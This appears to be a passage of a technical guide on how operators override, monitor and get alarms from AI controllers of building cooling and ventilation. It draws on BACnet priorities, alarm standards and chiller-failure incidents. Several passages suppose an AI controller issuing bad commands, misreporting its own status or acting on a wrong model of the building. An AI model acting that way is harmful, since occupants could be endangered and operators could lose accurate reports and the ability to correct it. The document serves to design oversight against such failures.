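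A hand-off-auto switch is a three-position switch on or near a motor's starter or drive. In "auto" the motor follows the building management system (BMS), in "off" it stops, and in "hand" it runs regardless of what the BMS commands. The switch still works when the BMS server, the network and the AI have all failed, as long as the motor and its drive have power.

Someone has to be in the plant room to turn a hand-off-auto switch, which can mean a long drive at night. The "hand" setting can also be dangerous if an electrician has wired a protective device, such as a frost thermostat, only into the automatic circuit. The "off" setting doesn't make a fan safe to work on. Before reaching inside, a technician has to isolate the electrical supply and lock it off.

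The AI may not detect that someone has turned the switch. If it commands 60% while the fan runs at full speed, its records will overstate how much cooling 60% provides. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for hotel cooling valves that trains on the command actually executed instead of the one it recommended. That works for overrides made in software. To detect a hand switch override, the software needs a signal from the switch or a measurement from the motor.

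A software control at the equipment is a compromise because, unlike a hand-off-auto switch, it needs a working controller. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* assigns level 7 to operation at the control cabinet, level 8 to the operator's screen and level 15 to the automatic program, with lower numbers taking priority. Someone at the machine can therefore override the operator at the desk, which makes sense if the person at the machine can see a leak.

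A mode switch in the BMS should clear every AI slot and return the whole plant to the sequence of operations in one action. Overriding one device at a time is a poor way to do this. Luo and colleagues' controller sent twelve commands in each cycle, and an operator who released only some of them could leave the pumps under the old rules while the chillers still used the AI's temperature settings.

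The screen should also show the mode actually in force. During testing, Ali and colleagues found that 78 of 104 hotel units reported the AI as active while the software was sending them no commands. That mistake was harmless, but it would be much worse if a screen showed the AI as off while its commands still controlled the valves.

### Changing over gradually

When control passes from one source to another, the two may disagree by a lot. A sudden change can upset the pressure in a duct or make other loops overreact. Ali and colleagues limit each new valve position to ten percentage points from the last:

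new position = last position + (AI's choice − last position, limited to ±10)

The result also has to stay between 0 and 100%. The "last position" is the last command executed, whoever issued it. Suppose an operator has held a valve at 100% and the AI chooses 60%. After the operator releases the valve, it moves to 90, 80, 70 and then 60% over four five-minute cycles. If the software counted from its own earlier choice of 60%, the valve would drop 40 points at once.

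The priority array has no such limit. In the fan example, when the operator releases the override, the fan drops immediately from 100% to 60% because the AI's command is already in its slot. One solution is for the AI to copy the actual speed into its slot during an override, then change it gradually once the override ends. But if the connection fails during the override, the copied 100% stays in the slot, and the fan stays at 100% after the release until the heartbeat timer clears the slot.

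The old control loops need preparation too. Many add up past errors to decide how far to open a valve. If a loop keeps adding while the AI controls the valve, the total can grow so large that the valve opens fully at the changeover. Engineers prevent this by starting the loop from the valve's current position.

Emergency commands must bypass the gradual change. A fan running at 60% would take about half an hour to stop after a smoke alarm if it slowed by ten percentage points every five minutes.

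### When an override should expire

Operators forget to release overrides, so many systems make some of them temporary. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Lighting Control*, a copy of a Siemens manual, describes central commands that are permanent at priority level 8 and temporary at level 13. An AI writing at level 10 in such a system would outrank the operator's temporary override, which would then have no effect.

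An override can also end too soon. For example, a temperature sensor might read low, so the AI lets a building get too warm. At 22:00 an operator sets the chiller's setpoint by hand and goes home. A four-hour limit on the override returns control to the AI at 02:00, when the sensor is still broken and nobody is there.

The reason for an override is a better guide to how long it should last than a single time limit. A request for extra cooling during a meeting can safely expire when the meeting ends. An override for a faulty sensor should last until someone confirms the repair, with reminders so that it isn't left in place for months. If a time limit is unavoidable, the system should warn someone who can extend the override before it expires.

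### Why an override must not depend on what it overrides

An override is useful only if it still works when the AI fails. If a single fault can both make the AI misbehave and disable the override, the override gives no protection against that fault, however reliable it is otherwise.

A manual override is much more likely to fail when needed if the fault that makes it necessary can also disable it. Suppose an AI needs overruling ten times a year, and the override is out of order 1% of the time. If the two problems are unrelated, the override fails when needed about once in ten years. But if half of those ten occasions start with a network fault that also disconnects the operator's screen, the override fails about five times a year, even if the screen still works 99% of the time.

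What an override depends on is determined by where it is in the building's control system. *A critical review of cyber-physical security for building automation systems* (2022) describes a European division of building systems into management, automation and field levels. An override on a management screen typically needs the server, the network and the local controller. A button wired to the local controller needs only the controller, and a hand-off-auto switch needs none of the three. If the override screen is a page in the AI vendor's cloud service, it also needs the internet connection and the vendor, so an outage that leaves a fan on its old command would also make the override unusable.

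The same reasoning applies to the software that monitors the AI. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) compares running a watchdog, a program that detects when another has stopped, on the same computer as the program it monitors and on a separate one. On the same computer, it reacts faster and uses fewer resources, but a crash is more likely to stop both programs unnoticed. *Doberman* (2026), a control system for laboratory experiments, lets a computer in another building monitor its heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running, so that a power or network failure can't block the warning.

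In Ali and colleagues' hotel system, bad training can't alter the safety envelope, but the envelope shares one small computer with the learning software and the connection to the building management system (BMS). If that computer fails, it can't send new bad commands, but nothing on it can withdraw the last one either, so the BMS has to.

An override can't be completely independent of the AI, because both control the same fan and usually share a power supply. Adding more separation costs money, and separate controls can confuse the people who use them. A hotel needs at least one way to stop the AI without relying on the AI's computer, its connection or its vendor's login, but it doesn't need two networks just to adjust the settings in a bedroom.

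### Should automatic protection come first?

There is a good argument for putting most of the effort into the safety envelope and automatic fallback, and treating the manual override as a last resort. Software checks every command the same way at any hour. An operator has to notice a problem, understand it and reach a control, by which time the AI may have run several more cycles. Engineers can also test an automatic response in advance, while a tired technician may do something untested. An override can also create danger, because it may let a person force equipment into a state that the envelope would have prevented the AI from choosing.

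*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a fallback for buildings, power and transport that takes effect without anyone having to trigger it. Software compares the system's behaviour with fixed limits. When the system breaks a limit, the software records the evidence, notifies the people concerned and switches to a fallback that engineers have already checked in drills and simulations. In buildings, the fallback keeps temperature and air quality within bounds and disables aggressive energy-saving settings where vulnerable people may be present.

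Ali and colleagues' ten-point limit slows a bad decision but doesn't stop it. A valve can still go from closed to fully open in ten cycles, or 50 minutes. Their software also removes the AI from control automatically, but only when the measured rate of violations reaches 60%, and guests could be uncomfortable for much of the day before that happened. So far the system has run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs the AI's commands without carrying them out. The automatic removal has therefore never been used while the AI was controlling a real room.

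Limits also miss plausible errors, such as the stuck sensor in the chiller plant. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that models can also fail without warning when a building's use changes, because their confidence stays high. *CityLearn v3* (2026), a simulation framework for energy systems, sorts failures into measurement, forecast, command and equipment failures. Applying these categories to a building with an AI controller shows where each safeguard stops helping.

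| Failure | Safety envelope | Automatic fallback | Manual override |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses an extreme command | Blocks or limits it | Can take over if it continues | Seldom needed |
| AI's connection drops | No help | Heartbeat timer clears the old command | Works if it uses another route |
| Sensor reading is missing | Limits the resulting commands | Can take over at once | Works once someone notices |
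| Reading is wrong but believable | Limits the resulting commands | Usually doesn't start | Works once someone notices |
| Forecast is wrong | Limits the resulting commands | Starts only if a limit is broken | Works, but few people would notice |
| Command never reaches the fan | No help | Needs a check of the fan's actual speed | Works at the machine |
| Fan is broken | No help | Old rules command the same broken fan | Operator can start a spare, if there is one |

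Automatic protection should come first where minutes matter and engineers can state the limit in advance, as with freezing water or a lost connection. It can't replace manual override, because sensors don't detect every reason to step in. Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, mention wildfire smoke as an emergency to which predictive controls could respond. The controls can do so only if they have a smoke reading and a rule for using it. Without both, an AI may open the outdoor-air dampers to save energy on a cool, smoky evening while staying within its limits. An operator who smells the smoke would then have to close them.

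## How an alarm reaches someone who can act

A stuck sensor, unlike smoke, has no smell to alert an operator in the lobby, and at night there may be nobody in the building to notice its effects. The BMS then has to detect the fault and alert someone who can act in time.

### What deserves an alarm

An alarm is a signal that an abnormal condition needs a person to act within a stated time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alarm Management Guidance* (2014), which covers the laboratory's process facilities, says each alarm must require a specific action on the process. Keeping the operator informed is not a good enough reason for an alarm. Information that needs no immediate action becomes an advisory, which normally sounds no horn.

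The guidance also rules out alarms whose only response is to call somebody. That makes sense in a control room, where the operator can control the plant from the desk, but not in a building whose night alarms go to a security guard, who can do little more than phone a technician. A better test for a building is whether anyone on the escalation path can deal with the condition in time.

If a condition takes more than 30 minutes to become abnormal, LANL expects the operator to notice it during normal surveillance, without an alarm. An office block with nobody at the controls overnight has no such surveillance, so slow faults there need alarms as much as fast ones do.

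### From a freezer to the security office

The University of Queensland's *BMS Critical Alarms*, a 2022 design standard, sets out a complete alarm route for equipment such as laboratory freezers. Each freezer has an electrical contact that stays closed during normal operation. When the freezer gets too warm, the contact opens, and the building management system (BMS) treats the open circuit as an alarm. A cut cable or a loss of power also opens the circuit and raises an alarm. AI controllers mostly work from numbers, and a temperature sent as a number has no such fail-safe state.

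The controller in the freezer's building waits 20 minutes, in case someone has only left the door open. It then passes the alarm over the campus network to a second controller, which forwards it to the security office. Some freezers can phone their owners directly, but the university still wants security staff to get the alarm so they know that a researcher may be coming into an empty building at night.

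In buildings that use BACnet, the communication standard that also ranks commands, a notification class holds the delivery rules for a group of alarms. Chipkin's *What the Notification Class Object Is* places it in clause 12.21 of the standard's 2024 edition. Each sensor refers to a class instead of keeping its own list of recipients. According to WinCC OA's manual page *BACnet NOC*, the class sets a priority from 0 (most urgent) to 255, which can differ depending on whether a point becomes abnormal, develops a fault or returns to normal. The class also specifies which of these events a person must acknowledge, and lists the recipients with the days and hours when each can receive alarms.

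Alarm priorities are separate from the 16 levels that rank commands, so an alarm with priority 8 won't stop the AI from changing a fan's speed. Siemens' *Notification Class Object* suggests using 0 to 31 for life safety, 32 to 63 for protecting property, 64 to 95 for supervisory messages and 96 to 127 for equipment trouble.

Chipkin's *BACnet* reproduces an example for critical system alarms from the standard's 2004 edition. The priority is 3 when a point becomes abnormal and 10 for the other two events, and all three need acknowledgement. The first entry in the recipient list covers Monday to Friday. The device only notifies recipients whose listed days and hours match the time of the alarm. Without another entry for the weekend, a critical alarm on a Saturday would reach nobody, and a weekday test wouldn't reveal the problem.

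An alarm can also reach the server but not the operator. *Alarm Concept* describes a Siemens system in which a server assigns each alarm a second priority class before displaying it, and users see only alarms within their assigned scope. If a technician had just joined the on-call rota but their account didn't include the chiller plant, they wouldn't see an alarm when the chillers failed.

### The same temperature in two rooms

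ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a set of standard sequences of operation for HVAC, sorts alarms into four levels. An addendum, ASHRAE (2020), gives them these defaults:

| Level | Must an operator acknowledge the alarm before it can clear? | Time after clearing before it can sound again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None |
| 2 (critical) | Yes | 5 minutes |
| 3 | No | 24 hours |
| 4 | No | 7 days |

A fan that the BMS has switched on but isn't running raises a Level 2 alarm after 15 seconds. A fan that runs after the BMS has switched it off raises only a Level 4 alarm. A hand-off-auto switch left in "hand" would produce the same signal, so the Level 4 alarm can reveal a forgotten override at the machine.

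For room temperature, ASHRAE sets a Level 4 alarm when a zone stays 3°F above its cooling setpoint for ten minutes, and a Level 3 alarm at 5°F. Both alarms used to be one level more severe. The committee downgraded them to reduce the number of critical alarms, which is reasonable for offices.

*Buildings Are for Humans*, an article for building owners, points out that a reading of 78°F (about 26°C) may trigger the same alert in an operating theatre as in a conference room, although it is a safety problem in the first and a comfort problem in the second. Setpoints can partly correct for this. ASHRAE's Guideline 36, *High-Performance Sequences of Operation for HVAC Systems* (2018), gives an ordinary room a default cooling setpoint of 75°F when occupied and 90°F when empty, and a computer room 75°F day and night. A reading of 78°F is therefore above the setpoint in a computer room at any hour,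 but in an ordinary room only when it is occupied.

| Room | Cooling setpoint | Excess at 78°F | Alarm after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room, occupied | 75°F | 3°F | Level 4 |
| Meeting room, empty | 90°F | None | None |
| Computer room, any hour | 75°F | 3°F | Level 4 |
| Operating theatre | 72°F (assumed) | 6°F | Level 3 |

The theatre's setpoint is the top of the range the article gives as an example. Even with a much stricter setpoint, the theatre is only one level above the meeting room. Its alarm clears without anyone acknowledging it and then can't sound again for 24 hours. If the theatre overheats during a morning operation, recovers at noon and overheats again at three, the second event raises no alarm.

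The designer therefore has to base the priority on what would happen in the room. The *Building Automation Alarm Management Tool* from ASHE, a society of healthcare engineers, helps hospital staff define the risk, response and escalation for each type of alarm. An AI controller that serves both rooms needs the same information, because an energy saving that is harmless in the meeting room could endanger a patient in the theatre.

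### After someone presses "acknowledge"

BACnet can require the receiving device to confirm that it got the alarm, but that doesn't mean anyone has read it. An acknowledgement normally comes from a person, but it doesn't fix anything. In *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on faults in chemical processes, acknowledging an alarm likewise neither changes the process nor clears a protective interlock.

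*Make some alarming moves*, an article from the control-system maker Emerson, describes a 20-minute sample as typical of plants with no alarm management programme. The operators acknowledged all eight new alarms but acted on two. An escalation path that stops when someone acknowledges the alarm will sometimes stop before anyone has acted, for example when a technician silences the phone and goes back to sleep.

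A second timer could start when someone acknowledges the alarm and resume the escalation if the condition hasn't improved by the time a repair should have begun. Koidra's *Alarm severity levels* describes other safeguards for an AI controller of greenhouse climates. Users can't mute a critical alarm or opt out of receiving it, and they have to explain how they responded. A critical alarm, unlike a warning, can also switch the AI off.

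The notification class handles the first delivery. It has no setting for what should happen if nobody acknowledges the alarm within ten minutes, so the BMS or a separate notification service has to run the escalation timer. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a more complete arrangement at a physics laboratory. The system sends critical alarms at any hour and holds the rest until business hours. It texts a phone carried by one named coordinator and emails a short list of experts. A critical alarm also goes to the laboratory's dispatch centre, which has an ordered list of experts to call.

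Koidra instead sends critical alarms to everyone with access to the affected zone. This avoids waiting for one person to respond before trying the next, but each recipient may assume that someone else is going. Fermilab's method makes one person responsible and still provides a second route for the alarm if that person's phone is off.

### Alarms about the AI itself

An AI controller adds conditions that an ordinary alarm list doesn't include. For each one, someone has to decide what detects it and what the recipient should do.

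| Condition | How to detect it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Readings are stale or impossible | The timestamp is too old, or the value is physically implausible | Checks the sensor and the network |
| The plant rejects a command | The executed command differs from the AI's | Finds the limit or higher-priority command that blocked it |
| The AI has no permitted action left | Every option breaks a limit | Checks for lost cooling capacity or a wrong limit |
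| The plant has entered fallback | The BMS has withdrawn the AI's commands | Confirms that the old sequence works, then looks for the cause |
| An override is still active | Its review time has passed | Renews or releases it |

Only some events justify a phone call at night. A single rejected command can go in a log, but a series of them suggests that the AI's model of the plant no longer matches the plant. An active override is an advisory until its review time. If the system enters fallback, the alarm can usually wait until morning as long as the rooms stay within their limits. If the temperature keeps rising, the alarm must be immediate, because the old control sequence isn't controlling it either.

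If no combination of commands passes the limit check in a controller like Luo and colleagues', that can be an early warning that the plant is about to run short of cooling. Another possible cause is that the controller's neural networks disagree too much for any combination to pass. The alarm should show which limit ruled out the last options so that the technician doesn't have to reconstruct the decision.

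A single fault can trigger most of the alarms in the table. If the network link fails, the readings go stale, the AI stops producing valid commands and the plant enters fallback, all within a few minutes. The technician needs to see the failed link first. *OperAItor* describes the same pattern in chemical processes, where one broken piece of equipment raises several alarms while the controllers are already working at their limits to compensate.

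The AI should not be the only channel that reports these conditions, for the same reason that an override shouldn't depend on the AI. A crashed program can't report its own crash, and one with a wrong model of the building may not detect a problem. Either way, the operator's screen looks the same as it would if nothing were wrong.

The University of Queensland deals with this problem in its ordinary alarm system. The second controller checks whether each building's controller is online and, if one has been offline for 15 minutes, marks all of that building's alarms as "unreliable", a state separate from both "alarm" and "normal". The delay leaves time for a reboot, but it also means the security office could see an unverified "normal" for up to 15 minutes.

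When an AI controls the building, the BMS can detect most of the conditions in the table on its own, because it has the timestamps, the executed commands, the plant's mode and the list of overrides. Only the AI can report that it has run out of permitted actions, but the BMS can still detect that valid decisions have stopped arriving. The University of New South Wales standard *Automation and Control Systems* already separates alarms about the health of the BMS from those for plant, life safety and users' equipment. Alarms about the AI would fit naturally with the BMS health alarms.

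The University of Queensland's alarms all cross the same campus network, whichever controller raises them, so they are not fully independent. If the central controller fails, staff can still view alarms in the separate building controllers, but they have to remember to check there.

### How long there is to respond

The time available depends on how fast the room warms up:

time available = heat capacity × permitted temperature rise ÷ net heat gain

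Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm the room and its contents by one degree. Net heat gain is the heat entering the room minus the heat removed by whatever cooling remains. As an illustration with round numbers, two rooms might each need 10 megajoules (MJ) per degree. A real room needs its own measurements.

After its cooling fails, the server room gains heat at 100 kW and can tolerate a rise of 8°C. It reaches that limit after absorbing 80 MJ, which takes about 13 minutes. The office gains heat at 5 kW and can tolerate a rise of 4°C. It reaches its limit after absorbing 40 MJ, which takes about 133 minutes.

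Now assume that the first person on call doesn't answer:

| Step | Minutes | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for the first person to acknowledge | 5 | 7 |
| Escalate to a second person, who answers | 5 | 12 |
| Travel to the building | 20 | 32 |

When the technician arrives, the office has about 100 minutes left before it reaches its limit, but the server room passed its own limit 19 minutes earlier. Faster escalation wouldn't keep the server room within its limit, because the technician's journey alone takes longer than the 13 minutes available. An operator who can restore the cooling from a laptop has about six minutes to do so if the first call succeeds and just over one minute if it doesn't.

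Automatic protection therefore has to act first in the server room. If the AI caused the problem with a bad command, falling back to the sequence of operations may be enough. If a chiller has failed, fallback won't help, so the automatic response has to start a standby unit or shut down some servers. When an emergency needs someone on site, this chain takes about half an hour, plus the time the repair takes to work, so it can't protect a room that reaches its limit sooner.

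That threshold is much longer than the one for a staffed control room. LANL recommends considering an automatic interlock when a condition becomes abnormal in under five minutes, and requiring one when it does so in under two. This rule of thumb assumes an operator is already at the controls, so it would allow the server room to rely on a person even though, in an empty building, most of the response time is spent getting there.

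The calculation also assumes that the BMS detects the fault in two minutes. A check on whether a fan is running can do that, but a room temperature alarm often can't. The server room warms by 0.6 K a minute, so it reaches Guideline 36's Level 3 threshold of 3 K after five minutes. The alarm goes off only after another ten minutes, when the room has been over its limit for more than a minute. The University of Queensland's typical chilled-water alarm, which requires water above 12°C for 15 minutes, would also come too late.

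A technician could reach even the office too late. The office warms by only 0.03 K a minute, so the Level 3 alarm comes after 110 minutes. The rest of the chain takes another 30 minutes, so the technician arrives seven minutes after the deadline. The Level 4 alarm would leave plenty of time, coming after about 77 minutes, but it is the lowest level, and a building that holds minor alarms until business hours, as Fermilab does, wouldn't send it to anyone overnight.

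The formula assumes that the room stores 10 MJ per degree, but the air in a 500-cubic-metre room stores only about 0.6 MJ of that. The rest is in the equipment, furniture and walls, which take time to absorb heat, so the air reaching the servers can get hot well before the formula predicts. A designer should treat 13 minutes as optimistic until a test in the room supports it.

### One wrong check in fifty

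Suppose the BMS tests one of the AI's readings every five minutes, and the test wrongly reports a fault 2% of the time. That makes 288 tests a day and 8,640 in 30 days, so the number of false alarms is

8,640 × 0.02 ≈ 173

or nearly six a day. If the plant has two real faults in that month and the test catches both, then 173 of the 175 alarms are false. A technician who ignores every one of them will be right almost 99% of the time. Experiments on unreliable alarms show how people respond to such odds.

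The usual benchmarks for alarm rates come from ISA-18.2, a standard for the process industries, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises both. Each operator console should average about one alarm every ten minutes, and an average above two is poor. Under ISA-18.2, no ten-minute period should have more than ten alarms. The EEMUA figures come from the guide's third edition, which the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has replaced.

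An allowance of one alarm every ten minutes comes to 4,320 alarms in 30 days. The 173 false alarms come from a single test, but Luo and colleagues' controller had 24 readings that had to stay within limits. If each reading had its own test with the same error rate, the plant would produce about 4,150 false alarms a month, nearly the whole allowance, even with nothing wrong.

The benchmark also allows far too many alarms for someone on call at home. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that its figures suit large process plants with central control rooms, and that other industries need to calibrate their own. An operator at a console can easily handle six false alarms a day, but at that rate a building technician would get about two calls between ten at night and six in the morning, every night. Even staffed plants have often missed the target. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking*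 (2005), about a third of 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants met the guideline of one alarm in ten minutes.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to delay the alarm until two tests in a row have failed. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or about three and a half false alarms a month. Waiting for the second test delays the alarm by five minutes, which is acceptable in the office but not in the server room. Delay doesn't help with a sensor that stays wrong, since it will fail the second test too. The University of Queensland varies the delay with the danger, from 10 seconds for low oxygen to 20 minutes for a freezer.

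A related setting, hysteresis, stops an alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when a reading stays near the limit. With a limit of 27°C and hysteresis of 1°C, the alarm starts at 27°C and clears only below 26°C. A room whose temperature hovers around 27°C then raises one alarm instead of dozens.

Grouping combines alarms that have a common cause. LANL describes a common trouble alarm that starts with the first abnormal condition and clears only when all have ended. With this alarm, the failed network link would produce one message. But if a pump then stops while that message is still active, the technician gets no new alarm. The University of Queensland warns that one alarm can hide another in the same way when several freezers share an alarm input, so it gives each critical item its own input. A group is safer if the alarm sounds again for any new condition that needs a different response.

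Suppression stops an alarm from sounding even when its condition is present. It makes sense to suppress a low-flow alarm while the pump is deliberately off. Operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Without the time limit, someone has to remember to restore the alarm. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports that a particle accelerator operator bypassed an alarm and forgot about it until something else looked wrong. The University of Queensland uses a plug that holds the alarm at "normal" while a freezer is out of service, with a tag for the date and reason. If someone refills the freezer without removing the plug, a failure will not trigger an alarm in the security office.

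Guideline 36's waiting periods automatically suppress repeat alarms. This suits a door that someone keeps propping open, but it suits an AI controller much less well, because a bad policy can overheat the same room every afternoon and a Level 4 alarm would report it only about once a week. The BMS should keep counting the suppressed events so that an operator can see the pattern.

Raising an alarm's priority helps it get noticed only if few alarms have high priority. Under the benchmarks, about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority, 15% medium and 80% low. In a thesis on industrial alarm data, Hills found that engineers assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow. Before an explosion at a Texaco refinery, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, 87% of them high priority, according to *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer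 Interaction Technologies* (2021). If every AI-related alarm in a building starts out as critical, staff won't be able to use priority to pick out the one from the server room.

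## What incident records show

Public records of cooling failures come mostly from data centres, because customers notice quickly when servers go down and the large cloud companies publish reports afterwards. There is rarely a public record of an office overheating for a weekend. The best accounts of failures in other buildings come from official inquiries and journalists.

The accounts below describe conventional controls and human decisions, and none mentions an AI controller. But an AI controller would depend on the same kinds of chillers, switches and on-call staff when something went wrong, so the incidents are still useful evidence about overrides and alarms.

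### Thirteen chillers on a roof in Sydney

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centres in Sydney. The voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC and chillers in several of the buildings shut down. Some restarted automatically, but 13 didn't. According to Microsoft's account, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, staff went up to the roof and restarted the chillers by hand one at a time, moving from one data centre to the next.

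Staff reached the last five chillers too late. The chilled-water loop had become so warm that the chillers' own protection blocked a restart to prevent damage. Those five served two data halls, which had seven chillers between them and needed at least four. Servers began to shut down automatically as the halls warmed, and at 11:34 staff started switching off the rest remotely. The water then cooled enough for the chillers to restart at 12:12. Most services were back by 22:40, but the last took until 3 September.

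The manual restart therefore worked on eight of the 13 chillers. On the other five, the machine's protection blocked it, much as BACnet's priority level 5 for critical equipment outranks the operator's level 8. That ranking is sensible, but it meant operators had limited time to use the override, depending on the water temperature.

In its preliminary report, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, Microsoft said the night team was too small to restart the chillers in time on such a large site. It later explained that the three staff were only those available to reset chillers, and that other operations staff were also there. Microsoft temporarily increased the night team from three to seven, but concluded that the original team could have prevented the outage by starting with the chillers that served the greatest heat load.

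This conclusion is plausible because the team had time for eight restarts and the order determined which halls lost their cooling. It is also Microsoft's own judgement about something that didn't happen. The company has since changed its emergency procedure to put the highest loads first and updated the chiller management software to prevent restart failures.

Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centre operations in the Asia-Pacific region, argued that software should have restarted the chillers without manual work. His argument supports putting automatic protection first where minutes matter. But the chillers already had an automatic restart, and it failed on 13 of the 20 that Hughes said had faulted. A single voltage dip caused all 13 failures, so the two standby chillers gave the halls little protection. According to iTnews, only one of the two worked.

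Other specialists interviewed by Data Center Dynamics placed the fault elsewhere. John Booth of the consultancy Carbon3IT blamed a basic design flaw, saying the voltage dip should have triggered backup generators to keep the cooling running. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, had been involved in an incident similar to the one with Microsoft's chillers, in which the standby equipment failed to start and the water quickly became too warm for a restart.

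### Two cooling failures in 2026

Microsoft had another cooling failure on 29 May 2026, during a thunderstorm in its West US 2 region. The preliminary review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that parts of the cooling system faulted and locked out to protect the equipment. Temperature alerts arrived at 04:24 UTC. Staff began resetting chillers and fluid coolers at 04:31, but at 04:40 servers started to shut down because of the heat.

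Few buildings could match a seven-minute response at night, but it left only nine minutes before the shutdowns began. Several components needed repeated restart attempts, and temperatures did not return to their normal range until 06:00.

Microsoft planned to write clearer instructions for restoring the cooling, so that staff don't have to work out the steps under stress. It also began reviewing the protection logic, which appeared to prioritize protecting the equipment over keeping it running and caused a full lockout when partial cooling might have been possible. Loosening that logic to avoid outages also makes it easier for an AI controller to damage a chiller.

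The chillers shut down at a data centre in the Netherlands that another company runs for Google. Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a three-millisecond voltage drop at 16:24 Pacific time on 15 July 2026. The chiller controller went offline and could not signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing. The backup was unavailable because of known construction work.

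Staff restored the cooling by switching the pumps from "auto" to "hand", which bypassed the failed controller. But it didn't fully recover until 21:05, more than four and a half hours after the voltage drop. Google's timeline doesn't include when staff turned the switches, so it's unclear whether the delay came from finding the fault, reaching the pumps or cooling the hall down again.

The alarms reached different teams at different times. A storage team received a high-temperature alert at 16:32, eight minutes after the fault. Google's engineers learned of the power loss at about the same time, but according to Google Cloud, they were not alerted to the rising hall temperature until 17:44. By then, all six storage clusters had already shut down because of the heat. Monitoring for another service detected the problem at 17:52. The hall passed its safe limit at 18:29, when it reached 44°C,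 and staff finished shutting down the machines they could still reach at 19:55.

One team had a temperature alarm more than an hour before the wider alert. If alarms escalate only within each team, the people who control the pumps may have to wait for their own alarm. After the outage, the site connected a portable battery supply to the chiller controllers. Google also planned earlier temperature alerts, faster automatic shutdown and monthly joint emergency drills for the storage and data centre teams.

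The three incidents give real figures to set beside the 13 minutes calculated earlier for a server room:

| Incident | Minutes from the power disturbance to the first heat shutdowns | Minutes until temperatures were normal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sydney, 2023 | No more than 173 | 289 |
| Microsoft, West US 2, 2026 (preliminary) | 26 | 106 |
| Google, Netherlands, 2026 (storage clusters) | 68 | 281 |

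A technician who took half an hour to answer and travel could have arrived before the first shutdowns in the Netherlands, but would have been too late in West US 2. Arriving in time would have helped only if the technician knew which pump or chiller to go to.

### The lift switch at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. One of the first firefighters to arrive put a key into the lift control switch. According to Apps's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 44*, this should have sent both lifts to the ground floor and put one of them under the crew's manual control. The crew couldn't take control of either. Inside Housing's account of the public inquiry's first report lists this failure among the things that hampered the firefighters.

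The inquiry's fire safety expert had to reconstruct what the lifts had done. *Report of Dr Barbara Lane* compares how the lifts should have behaved with how they did behave, according to firefighters' testimony and CCTV images. In a building with a BMS, a log of each override and the equipment's measured response would make such a reconstruction much easier.

The inquiry later concluded that the switch had probably not been tested regularly, according to LEIA, the trade association for the British lift industry. Residents will report a lift that stops between floors, but they never use the firefighters' switch, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the next test or fire.

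The inquiry's first report had recommended regular inspection and testing of lifts that firefighters may need. England has since made monthly checks compulsory in high-rise residential buildings. The benefit of a short interval is easy to estimate. If faults occur at random, and each test finds any fault and leads to a prompt repair, then a fault goes unnoticed for about half the interval on average:

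share of time out of order ≈ faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a switch develops a fault once in 20 years. It is out of order about 0.2% of the time if it is tested monthly, 2.5% if tested yearly, and 21% if tested every ten years. Ten years is the longest default interval in the American model code for combined fire alarm and smoke control systems. The same reasoning applies to the button that switches an AI controller off, if staff rarely press it.

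We can't tell from Grenfell alone how many other switches would have failed. The headline of Apps's report quotes a witness who had never seen a fully compliant firefighting lift in a local authority building. That is worrying from someone in the field, but a lift can fall short of the standard in other ways and still have a working switch.

### When the utility locked the thermostats

Sometimes an override fails because someone has withdrawn it. On 30 August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado households for several hours during hot weather, after its Comanche 3 generating unit failed unexpectedly. The company told Colorado Public Radio (2022) that it could not notify customers because the unit failed too quickly.

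Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes a customer whose thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) when it was about 90°F outside. Other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C) on social media, but their posts don't establish how hot a typical home became.

The households had volunteered for the scheme in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Xcel had adjusted their thermostats 35 times before, and Colorado Public Radio reports that customers could override the change each time. In Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022), a company spokesperson called the August event the first time in six years that Xcel had "activated control" of the thermostats. That is consistent with the 35 earlier adjustments only if "control" means a setting that the customer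 can't change.

A household that had used the override during earlier events had good reason to think it worked, but those events were ordinary and the emergency had a different rule. Similarly, testing an override under normal conditions doesn't show whether it will work in an emergency if the software handles emergencies in a separate mode.

Xcel had a serious argument for the lock, because if most customers override the change when the grid is short of power, the scheme saves little, and a blackout would leave everyone without cooling. The argument is weaker for a household with a frail or ill person, who may be in danger at an indoor temperature that others merely dislike. The override clause in California's thermostat specification would not allow such a lock. A scheme with a lock needs an exception for people at medical risk, and its operator should tell customers about the lock before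 they join.

### Failures that people caused

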